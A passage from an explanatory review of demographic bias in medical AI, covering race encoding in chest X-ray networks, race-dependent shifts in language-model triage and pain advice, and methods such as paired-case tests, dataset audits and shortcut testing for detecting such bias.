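| Effusion missed, CheXpert | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |
| Effusion missed, MIMIC-CXR | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |

Rebalancing removed most of the gap for "no finding" but had almost no effect on the gap for effusion. On MIMIC-CXR, a different threshold could fix the effusion gap, because the network ranked Black patients at least as accurately as White patients (AUROC 0.90 against 0.89). On CheXpert, it ranked Black patients slightly less accurately (0.85 against 0.87). When the researchers tested each network on the other collection, the gaps stayed much the same, which suggests that they depended more on the test patients than on what the network had learned. But both collections come from American teaching hospitals, so networks trained on either could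 have learned some of the same biases.

Rebalancing cannot correct wrong labels. Software extracted the labels in these collections from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether it works equally well for different groups. The reports may also be wrong. Faulty labels can create a gap between groups or hide one. If doctors overlook mild disease more often in Black patients, the Black patients labeled ill will tend to be the obvious cases, which a network is less likely to miss. Its measured underdiagnosis rate for Black patients will then be too low.

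The rebalanced test helps explain why a gap exists, while the original test estimates what would happen to the hospital's actual patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosing one group puts its members at a disadvantage even if a lower rate of disease explains the error.

Glocker and colleagues tested for use of race more directly by examining whether the features that vary with disease also vary with race. They found no strong evidence that the networks used race. In some statistical tests, however, being Black was associated with the network's score for effusion, the diagnosis with the persistent gap, and the researchers warn that their method could miss weak effects. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes a similar analysis of a foundation model, a large general-purpose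 network that developers adapt to particular tasks. Features related to disease detection differed significantly between Asian and Black patients. This is more direct evidence about diagnosis than a probe provides, but such features could also differ because the groups have different diseases.

### Encoding and errors in 3,456 networks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared many networks to see whether their encoding of patient attributes was connected to their errors. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes, six training methods, twelve settings and three random starting points. The tasks were "no finding", effusion, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. The attributes were age, race, sex, and race and sex together. For each network,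 they measured how well a probe could predict the attribute from the network's features, and the fairness gap, which is the difference in how often the network missed illness in two groups, such as Black and White patients.

The gaps were as large as 30 percentage points for age. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. For race and effusion, the correlation was 0.71, so differences in encoding statistically accounted for about half of the variation in the gap (0.71² = 0.50). The paper reports correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 for four other combinations.

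This is stronger evidence than a probe on a single network, because the pattern would be less likely if encoding had nothing to do with diagnosis. But it is still a correlation, and differences in the networks' training settings could have affected both encoding and errors. For instance, a network that fits its training data more closely might retain more information about race and reproduce more of the label errors. The abstract says the study confirms that imaging models use demographic shortcuts, but the main text acknowledges that a model may encode demographic information without using it.

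Some of the training methods were meant to reduce the gaps, for example by making the patient's group harder to infer from the features, and these methods worked on new patients from the same hospital. Ordinary networks had a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults in how often they missed an enlarged heart. The better methods closed that gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

Among networks trained to predict "no finding", those with smaller racial gaps in missed illness tended to have larger racial gaps in calibration (R = −0.64). A simplified case shows why reducing one gap can widen the other. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of X-rays from White patients and 16% of those from Black patients show an effusion. If an image gives no indication either way, the calibrated prediction is 27% for a White patient and 16% for a Black patient. Doctors who act on any risk above 20% would then follow up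 the White patients and miss the Black patients who have an effusion. Giving everyone the same score would avoid this gap, but the score would be wrong on average for at least one group. The calibrated network in this case uses race and causes underdiagnosis even though every label is correct.

Smaller gaps in Boston did not reliably mean smaller gaps elsewhere. The researchers tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate on the other collections. To test whether the same held for fairness, the researchers correlated the gaps in Boston with the gaps elsewhere for each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute. The correlation was at least 0.5 in eight combinations, positive but weaker in three, and negative in five. Where it was negative, networks that looked fairer in Boston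 tended to be less fair elsewhere. Only CheXpert among the other collections recorded race, so the findings about race compare just two hospitals.

A gap in error rates between men and women can appear when a model is used on patients from another place. A network trained at Stanford wrongly called ill men and ill women healthy at almost the same rate there. On the Boston patients, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

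Developers with data from only one hospital therefore need another way to choose a network that will be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the network whose features encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, recommends that hospitals with enough data train models on their own patients.

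### A foundation model and three radiologists

Yuzhe Yang, the first author of that study, also led *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a newer kind of model, CheXzero, with human experts. CheXzero learned from MIMIC-CXR images and their accompanying reports, without any disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, it compares an X-ray with two sentences, one stating that the patient has pneumonia and the other that the patient does not, and measures which is the closer match. CheXzero could still learn radiologists' errors, because the reports contain their judgements.

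On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, the model matched or outperformed three radiologists overall, with an AUROC of 0.94 for effusion. But for each of three main conditions, the gaps between patient groups in how often it missed illness were larger than the radiologists' average gaps, including the gap between Black and White patients. In tests on the much larger MIMIC-CXR collection, the model also called ill patients healthy more often if they were Black, female or aged 18 to 40.

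The comparison with radiologists is less certain than the paper's statistics make it look. About 5% of the X-rays in CheXpert come from Black patients. If the 666 test images are similar, only about 36 do, and fewer would show any one condition. For one condition, the paper gives a P value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the difference in racial gaps, which is far smaller than so few patients could justify. It is probably that small because the researchers resampled the same X-rays 1,000 times. The correct answers also came from radiologists, who may make some of the same mistakes as the three in the study, and this would make human gaps look smaller.

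The researchers also asked three radiologists with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging to guess the age, sex and race of patients from 480 X-rays. For race, they did only slightly better than chance. A probe on the model reached 0.78 for Black patients. The probe had an advantage because it learned from labeled examples, while the radiologists had no training in the task. Glocker and colleagues also obtained 0.78 on CheXpert with the network trained on photographs, but the two results can't be compared directly because the test images were different.

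The study shows that the same model encodes race and makes unequal errors across patient groups, but it does not show whether the two are related. Yang and colleagues also added the patient's group to the sentences, for example by mentioning a Black or a female patient. This reduced the gaps between groups for some conditions but not for pneumonia. Mentioning race in the text can therefore change the model's diagnoses, but this does not show whether the model was already using the race it could detect in the image.

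### Does race change the diagnosis?

Changing what a network can learn about race comes closer to testing whether it uses race to diagnose than measuring the network as it is. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that a training method that removes demographic information from the features led to the smallest average gaps between demographic groups at other hospitals. We would expect this if the networks had been using that information. But the method can also alter other features, and the average includes gaps by age and sex as well as race.

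Jones and Glocker's experiment with deliberately altered labels gives clearer evidence that networks can use a patient's group. The altered labels did damage only where a classifier could tell the groups apart with an AUROC above 0.9, and the AUROCs for race in chest X-rays are in that range. A network trained on labels that understate illness in Black patients could therefore learn to understate it too. The experiment does not show how common or how large such errors are in hospitals' real labels. Even proof that a network uses race would not show that race is a shortcut, because disease can be more common in one group, and further tests are needed to distinguish the two cases.

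In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), Sutariya and Petersen argue that racial shortcuts play at most a minor part in chest X-ray models, because gaps tend to disappear after researchers control for confounders. The results for "no finding" fit this view better than those for effusion. Controlling for a confounder can also hide part of the problem. If a hospital X-rays Black patients under different conditions because it treats them differently, those conditions are one way race affects the diagnosis. Lotter found that correcting for acquisition settings reduced underdiagnosis bias, so developers may be able to narrow the gap without first knowing whether a network uses race.

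## Do language models treat patients differently by race?

The models described so far learned from the records or scans of particular groups of patients. A general language model such as GPT-4 learns from text, and its developers do not train it to predict any hospital's outcomes. But that text also contains links between race and illness, behaviour and treatment. A model can learn those links and give different advice about a Black patient and a White patient with the same symptoms.

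### How a model learns about race from text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a passage, so the next word serves as the label. If 60 of 100 passages about a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, describe the patient as Black, the model learns to give the word "Black" a probability of about 60%. That probability reflects which patients authors chose to describe, even if the real mix of patients is different.

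Zack and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in four clinical support roles, according to their employer, Brigham and Women's Hospital. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* reports that when GPT-4 was asked to describe a case of sarcoidosis, it made the patient Black 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time. Zack and colleagues acknowledged that some diseases are more common in some groups, but found that GPT-4 exaggerated these differences into stereotypes, according to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT perpetuates racial and gender biases*.

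Models can also pick up false medical claims. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023) tested four models on nine questions, five times each. Every model sometimes repeated debunked ideas about race, though not always when asked the same question again.

Clinical notes are another source of such associations, because they contain doctors' descriptions of patients as well as test results. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) measures how mentioning a patient's demographic group changes the probability that a language model trained on hospital notes gives to words about the patient's behaviour.

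### The paired-case test

To find out whether such associations affect advice, researchers submit the same case twice, changing only the patient's described race. For case *i*, the difference is

*d*ᵢ = answer(Black version) − answer(White version),

and the researchers average *d* over many cases. Since the two patients have identical symptoms, the test avoids the confounding that complicates comparisons of real patients. It still has to deal with chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can give two answers to the same text. Chance should produce about as many differences in one direction as in the other, so an imbalance is better evidence of an effect of race than the number of differences.

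*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) applies a fuller version of this design to 24 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each case appears with eight identities, covering four races and two sexes. The patient's race is stated in one condition and suggested only by the name in another. The main tests leave out the patient's own pain rating, so the model has to judge how bad the pain is.

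In early tests, language models tended to favour White patients. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier research, reports that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for Black patients in the study by Zack and colleagues. The review also includes studies that found little or no racial difference. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yifan Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 tended to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. The cost predictions resemble the difference in spending that biased Optum's model, although nobody had trained the GPT models on insurance claims.

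Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest of the 2025 studies, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six from each model for each version of a case. The models "occasionally" changed their recommendations with the patient's background. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for cases labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for the number of comparisons.

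The study's most quoted figure, which is not about race, is that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. *AI health literacy* compares this with the rate for other groups, while TechTarget compares it with how often an assessment was clinically indicated. Only TechTarget's comparison implies that most of the recommendations were unnecessary.

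### Twenty teams and 120 emergency cases

Developers increasingly have several copies of a language model discuss a case as a team before deciding. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this discussion removes racial differences. They wrote short descriptions of 120 real emergency visits from the Boston hospital's records and varied only the stated race, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male".

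Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first rated the patient's urgency independently, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), and then revised their answers over two rounds of discussion. A final step combined the answers into a decision. The researchers used five models and four arrangements that determined which copies could read each other's answers. They ran each of the resulting 20 teams three times.

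The Black versions received more urgent ratings on average than the White versions in 57 of the 60 runs, and the averages were equal in the other three. The table shows the models' answers before discussion (1,440 comparisons per model) and the average gap in the teams' final decisions.

| Model | Comparisons with different ratings | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Gap in team decisions, in levels |
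|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019–0.069 |
| MedGemma 27B | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039–0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025–0.042 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039–0.061 |

The gap is small but very consistent in direction. For example, one arrangement of Qwen3 rated the Black version more urgent in 23 of 360 pairs and the White version more urgent in 6. The difference of 17 pairs, divided by 360, gives the average gap of 0.047 levels. Some of the 29 disagreements were probably due to chance, since the same White version could receive a 4 in one run and a 3 in the next.

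Discussion among copies of a model can't be expected to remove a bias they all share. If each copy's rating is the right answer plus a shared error *b* and an error of its own, averaging five ratings shrinks the individual errors but leaves *b* unchanged. In one case, a man had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies of Qwen3 gave the White version a rating of 3. Three gave the Black version a 2, and the other two changed their ratings to 2 after one round of discussion. A team with one copy of each of the five models had a smaller average gap, 0.017 levels, but still favoured the Black version in every run.

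### What does a more urgent rating mean?

The shift is the opposite of what observational studies of human triage have found. In these studies, staff gave Black and Hispanic patients less urgent ratings than White patients with the same main complaint, according to *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026). The paper cautions that unequal access to care confounds the studies, so the differences may not reflect staff errors.

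The models' shift would be a useful correction only if it helped the patients whom staff underestimate. The models had no information about who those patients were and responded only to a word giving the patient's race. On average, they also rated Hispanic patients as more urgent than White patients in 19 of the 20 teams, and Asian patients as more urgent than White patients in 18. Wang and colleagues argue that even a favourable shift causes harm if it depends on identity, because emergency departments have limited capacity and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. Moving one patient up a queue also makes others wait longer.

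For an individual patient, the models' ordinary errors matter more than the racial gap. A single copy's rating differed from the urgency recorded at the hospital by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average. Most of the models rated urgency below the hospital's level more often than above it, so raising Black patients' ratings could make the models look slightly more accurate. The hospital's ratings can't be used to judge whether the shift is justified, because they are human judgements and may contain the disparity in question.

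### Checks that look at one patient at a time

Wang and colleagues call the effect "disparity laundering" because each decision looks reasonable by itself. A reviewer who reads only the Black patient's file, or only the White patient's, sees five copies agreeing on a defensible rating. Comparing accuracy by race doesn't reveal the gap either, because the models' average errors were almost the same for both groups.

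The paper warns that testing each model separately cannot establish that a team of models is safe. For race, however, its own results show that a paired test of a single model would have revealed the gap, because all five models favoured the Black version before any discussion. Checks that examine one version at a time miss this gap. Teams can still change the size of the gap, so a hospital would need to repeat the paired test on the complete system.

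There is little evidence of a bias that single-model tests miss, and what there is concerns sex. In one arrangement of Qwen3, recommendations for scans shifted in ten cases during the first round of discussion, all towards men. The difference had disappeared by the final decision, so it would not have changed anyone's care.

When the researchers had teams of Qwen3 and Mistral explain their ratings, 62 of 720 pairs still ended with different decisions, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Hiding the patient's race from the final step changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels, because the ratings it received already reflected race. Removing race from every copy's text eliminated the gap by design and barely affected accuracy. Removing it from full clinical notes would be harder, because models can infer race from them even when it is not stated.

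### Features tied to race inside a model

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for race inside two small Google models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the list of numbers that a model computes for each word as a sum of simpler patterns. In outline,

**h** ≈ **b** + *z*₁**w**₁ + *z*₂**w**₂ + … + *z*ₙ**w**ₙ,

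where **h** is the model's list of numbers, **b** is a constant, each **w** is a fixed pattern and each *z* is its strength. There were about 16,000 patterns, or features. Only a few are active for any one word, which makes it easier to find out what each responds to.

The researchers trained a probe to predict whether patients were Black or White from the features active in their discharge summaries. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but how strongly a single feature was active predicted a patient's race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. The feature was active on "African-American" and on conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

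Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature could affect answers by increasing its strength while the models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays. This raised the share of answers that the patient was at risk of becoming "belligerent" by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for White patients had little effect. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason.

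This shows that the feature can change an answer, but not that race alone caused the change. Because the feature also responds to violence and prison, strengthening it may have suggested a violent patient directly, rather than through race. The feature was also strengthened artificially, so the size of the effect doesn't show how much the models rely on the feature when they read an ordinary note.

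Suppressing the feature is a better test of that. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients with three conditions, most of the patients were Black. Suppressing the feature reduced the share of Black patients more than telling the models to avoid stereotypes did.

| Condition and model | Black patients, no change | With instruction | With feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
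| High blood pressure in pregnancy, 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Suppression did little in more realistic tasks. The researchers gave the models summaries of real hospital stays, stated that the patient was Black or White, and asked whether the text suggested one of the same conditions. For fibroids, describing the patient as Black raised the log odds of "yes" by 0.51 on average, enough to move a probability of 50% to 62%. Suppressing all the features they had linked to race reduced this increase by only 0.05. Suppression slightly narrowed the racial gap in two of five combinations of task and model and had no effect in the other three.

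Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts in longer texts, so removing it could also remove useful clinical information. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better. It reduced the gap in four of the five combinations but overcorrected in the cocaine task. In the study by Wang and colleagues, warning every copy about bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. A hospital can't assume that an instruction that works for one model and task will work for another.

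### Is every difference a bias?

Race can be clinically relevant, so a paired test shows that race changed a model's answer but not that the change was wrong. The evidence that it was wrong is stronger when the right answer is the same for every patient. Ahsan and Wallace tested two models on 100 scenarios from Q-Pain, in which every patient should receive pain medication. The smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients. Real differences in disease can't explain both results.

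They also seem unlikely to explain all of the shift in triage, because Black, Hispanic and Asian patients have different patterns of disease from one another, but all three groups nearly always received more urgent average ratings than White patients. In some cases, though, race might reasonably change a doctor's estimate of risk. Determining which changes were justified would require the patients' outcomes or doctors' judgements.

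Short test cases are also artificial. They often state race in the first line, whereas few of the discharge summaries did so, and a long record gives a model much more information. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* includes a test on real case reports, where changing the demographic labels still shifted ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, with a "bias rate" of 90%. According to the paper, this measure captures relative bias in a controlled setting and does not directly predict clinical errors. The 90% is not comparable with the 6% to 11% of triage ratings that differed in *Disparity Laundering*.

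Results for one model also may not apply to its successors. The five models that Wang and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, includes a model released in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This model recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Black patients than for White patients (a difference of 0.016 on the study's scale) and gave Black patients a slightly worse prognosis (0.055). It also recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Asian patients than for White patients, but gave them a better prognosis. All these differences were statistically significant, but with so many assessments, even differences too small to matter to a patient can reach statistical significance.

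## How can a shortcut be detected?

The paired-case test works on text because a researcher can change one word of a case without changing the symptoms. An X-ray or a year of blood results has no such word, so auditors of models that use these data rely on less direct methods. Some of these methods need only the training data, while others need access to the model's internal features or the means to retrain it many times.

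### Checks on the data

An auditor can start by listing the model's inputs with the time at which the hospital's system stored each one. The auditor must then remove any input stored after the moment of prediction, including the discharge codes that gave an AUROC of 0.97 for death in hospital. This check takes little work, but it doesn't catch shortcuts that were already available at the moment of prediction, such as a blood test ordered at 4 a.m.

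The next step is to predict the label from race, hospital, scanner or date alone. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% did. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network with the same AUROC on these data may have learned only to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from.

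An attribute that predicts the label is only a risk if the model can detect it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, measure both properties with a method called G-AUDIT, which Johns Hopkins University developed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), worked only on images. An attribute's utility is the amount by which knowing it reduces uncertainty about the label:

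utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute),

where H is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the images, text or tables that the diagnostic model will receive. They then calculate how much its predictions reveal about the true attribute. If the disease itself changes the image, they train separate networks on ill and healthy patients. Otherwise a network could seem to detect the attribute when it had only detected the disease.

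They applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which a model would classify as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

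A photograph's size can reveal the camera or the clinic, even though it has nothing to do with cancer. Drenkow and colleagues resized all the photographs to the same dimensions before the audit, but a network could still recover the original height. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes how such a shortcut could arise. A cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic use different cameras, and the cancer clinic's photographs often include a ruler because doctors there track tumour growth. A network that associates rulers with cancer would be of little use to someone photographing a mole with a phone.

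A shortcut can do a lot of harm even when its utility is as small as 0.05. In the hypothetical hospital with two equally ill groups, knowing a patient's group removes only about 2% of the uncertainty about the label, yet a model that used the group led the clinic to miss every ill person in group B.

To see how utility relates to a loss of performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the photographs and varied how closely it matched the label. They then tested the trained networks on photographs in which the mark always appeared with the wrong label. When the mark had about the same utility as image height, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because a new clinic is more likely to lack the association than to reverse it.

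G-AUDIT also flagged traces of care in other kinds of data. In intensive care records, the most detectable attributes included a missing temperature and ventilator use. Another audit covered three tasks in which a model would check 5,201 excerpts from clinical notes for stigmatising language. Medical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of those tasks. This result does not rule out unequal treatment by race, since about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

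The audit covers only recorded attributes, and it measures whether a model could use them as shortcuts, not whether it does. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate risk factor. A patient's age, for example, could have high utility and high detectability because the disease really is more common in old age. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave medical experts to judge whether an attribute is a shortcut.

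### Negative controls

A negative control is a task that a network should fail. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a simple network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They had more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* that a network could identify the clinical centre from a knee X-ray. If people near one centre eat more beans than people near another, a network that recognises the centre can predict bean eating better than chance. The researchers do not believe that the knees themselves contain this information. Medical Independent (2025) gives differences in X-ray equipment as an example of a confounder, and Hill told Healthcare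 in Europe that the network could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray.

Beer drinking is an imperfect control. If men in the study drank more beer than women, the network could have gained some accuracy from anatomy, through bone size, rather than from equipment. Assigning the trait at random would remove any link to anatomy, but also any link to equipment, so the control would detect only mistakes in the test procedure.

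The knee result shows that the images contain usable information unrelated to the joint, but not that a network trained to detect arthritis uses that information. If a network fails to predict beer drinking from a dataset, the dataset may still contain shortcuts, because a scanner can be associated with arthritis but not with beer drinking.

### Removing a suspect input

An auditor can remove an input from a trained model and measure how much accuracy falls. Kamran and colleagues did something similar when they excluded predictions that Epic's sepsis model made after doctors had ordered tests or treatment. With images, an auditor can cover part of the picture. *Mask of Truth* reports that networks can rely on irrelevant parts of medical images. The AUROC under different masks gave strong evidence of this in chest X-rays but showed no sign of a shortcut in retinal photographs used to detect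 glaucoma, though the paper warns that one could still be present.

One way to detect a shortcut is to remove an input and check whether the model's accuracy falls. If it does, the model was probably using that input. A steady accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the model may be getting the same information from what remains. For example, wheezing can substitute for asthma, and networks could still predict race from an X-ray after researchers blanked out any one of nine equal sections.

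*RoentMod* modifies chest X-rays synthetically, rather than covering parts of them, so that researchers can see how a diagnostic network responds. This is close to a paired-case test for images, provided the software changes only the feature being tested.

### Testing at another hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two sources and 0.815 on 3,807 X-rays from hospitals in Indiana. Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It relied partly on the metal tokens, which a pneumonia network can also use to predict disease indirectly.

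The network's AUROC was 0.931 for Mount Sinai and NIH patients pooled together, but only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. The pooled figure was higher because the AUROC compares pairs of ill and healthy patients, and in about three-quarters of those pairs the two came from different hospitals, so the network could rank them by recognising the hospital. The fall to 0.815 in Indiana therefore does not mean that the network read Indiana's X-rays less well. An auditor could have found the problem without any data from Indiana by calculating the AUROC for each hospital separately.

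To test whether different pneumonia rates at the two sources caused the shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each source varied.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
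| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the hospitals that supplied its training data. When the rates were unequal, it did much better at those hospitals but worse in Indiana, though how much worse is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays had a pneumonia label.

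A network trained only on one hospital's patients can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, versus 32.8% in the emergency department).

The same weakness affected networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* cites a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, which found that such networks could rely on confounders instead of signs of disease. Pooled data make this easy, because if the COVID-19 images come from one collection and the other images from another, any difference between the collections predicts the disease.

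External validation will miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network that detects the tube can score well wherever it is tested. Zech and colleagues point out that it might miss the condition in emergency patients, who don't have a tube yet. A poor external result doesn't prove a shortcut either, because hospitals label diseases differently. At Mount Sinai, for example, an X-ray was labeled as pneumonia if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility.

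### Shortcut testing

Age is harder to judge than a metal token because it does affect the risk of many diseases. Brown and colleagues therefore define a model's use of age as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving accuracy.

Their test starts with an ordinary diagnostic network, to which they add a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features. Training then adjusts those features to reduce

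disease loss + *λ* × age loss,

where the researchers choose *λ*. A positive *λ* makes the network encode age more strongly, a negative one makes it discard information about age, and zero gives the original network. They trained 125 networks, five for each of 25 values of *λ*. For each one, they used a probe to measure how much information about age remained, and calculated how much the error rates changed with the patient's age. If unfairness rises and falls with encoding, they conclude that the training produces a shortcut.

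They first tried this on NIH chest X-rays. Patients with an effusion were about three years older on average than those without, and the rank correlation between age encoding and unfairness was 0.22. When they removed some patients to widen the age difference to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, it was indistinguishable from zero. An ordinary accuracy test would have favoured the dataset with the strongest correlation, since the average AUROC was 0.90 with the wide age difference and 0.88 with the other two datasets.

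The experiment also shows that a probe alone reveals little about whether a network uses a shortcut. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which a probe could predict age about equally well, with an average error of around nine years. The networks' own error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data, and by 47% after training on the biased data.

To test for a race shortcut, Brown and colleagues trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images of Black and White patients, and deliberately changed how strongly the networks encoded race. Networks that encoded race more strongly had larger fairness gaps, with a correlation of 0.47, and some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original. Yang and colleagues had found similar correlations among their 3,456 networks, but those networks differed in many training settings. Changing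 the encoding deliberately makes it more likely that race was affecting the diagnosis, though the change could also have altered other features.

The test can also suggest that a model is not relying on a shortcut. A skin disease network recognised acne less often in older patients. People with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, so the network could have been using age as a shortcut. But unfairness did not clearly change with how strongly the network encoded age, so Brown and colleagues considered other causes, such as acne looking different in older skin.

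The acne result is only weak evidence against a shortcut, because the correlation of 0.18 (P = 0.07) was not far below the 0.22 that was taken as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

Shortcut testing is mainly a tool for developers. It requires the training data and enough computing power to train many networks, and it assesses a training method rather than one finished product. It indicates whether a shortcut is present, but not how much harm it does.

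### Shortcut or shared biology?

Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If removing information about age from a network's features makes its glaucoma predictions worse, there are two possible reasons. The network may have been treating old-looking eyes as ill, or the removal may have destroyed some of the signs of glaucoma. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls the first a shortcut and the second an overlap, and proposes a test to tell them apart.

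The test begins by subtracting the average features of patients under 60 from those of older patients, which gives a direction for age. Sharma finds a direction for sex in the same way. Erasure then removes the part of each patient's features that lies along a direction:

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **d**)**d**,

where **h** is the list of features and **d** is the direction, scaled to length 1. A simple classifier learns to predict the disease from what remains, and the fall in its AUROC is the cost of erasure.

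Sharma then pairs each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of age, and repeats the erasure on the pairs. Age and sex no longer predict the disease in these pairs, so erasing a shortcut based on them should not reduce accuracy. Erasure should still reduce accuracy if the disease and ageing change the image in similar ways. Removing any two directions can reduce accuracy somewhat, so Sharma subtracts the loss from erasing directions built from randomly shuffled ages and sexes, and averages the result over 20 different sets of pairs.

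Sharma tested six foundation models, three on retinal photographs and three on chest X-rays, in 12 combinations of model and task. Before matching, erasure lowered the AUROC in all 12, by 0.008 to 0.090. After matching on age and sex, the extra drop was within 0.001 of zero in all nine combinations that had enough patients. The other three used PAPILA, a small glaucoma dataset that yielded only 79 pairs, and matching on age alone removed the drop in those three. In four combinations, a small drop remained after matching on age and disappeared only after matching on sex too, so an auditor who matched only on age would have mistaken it for biology.

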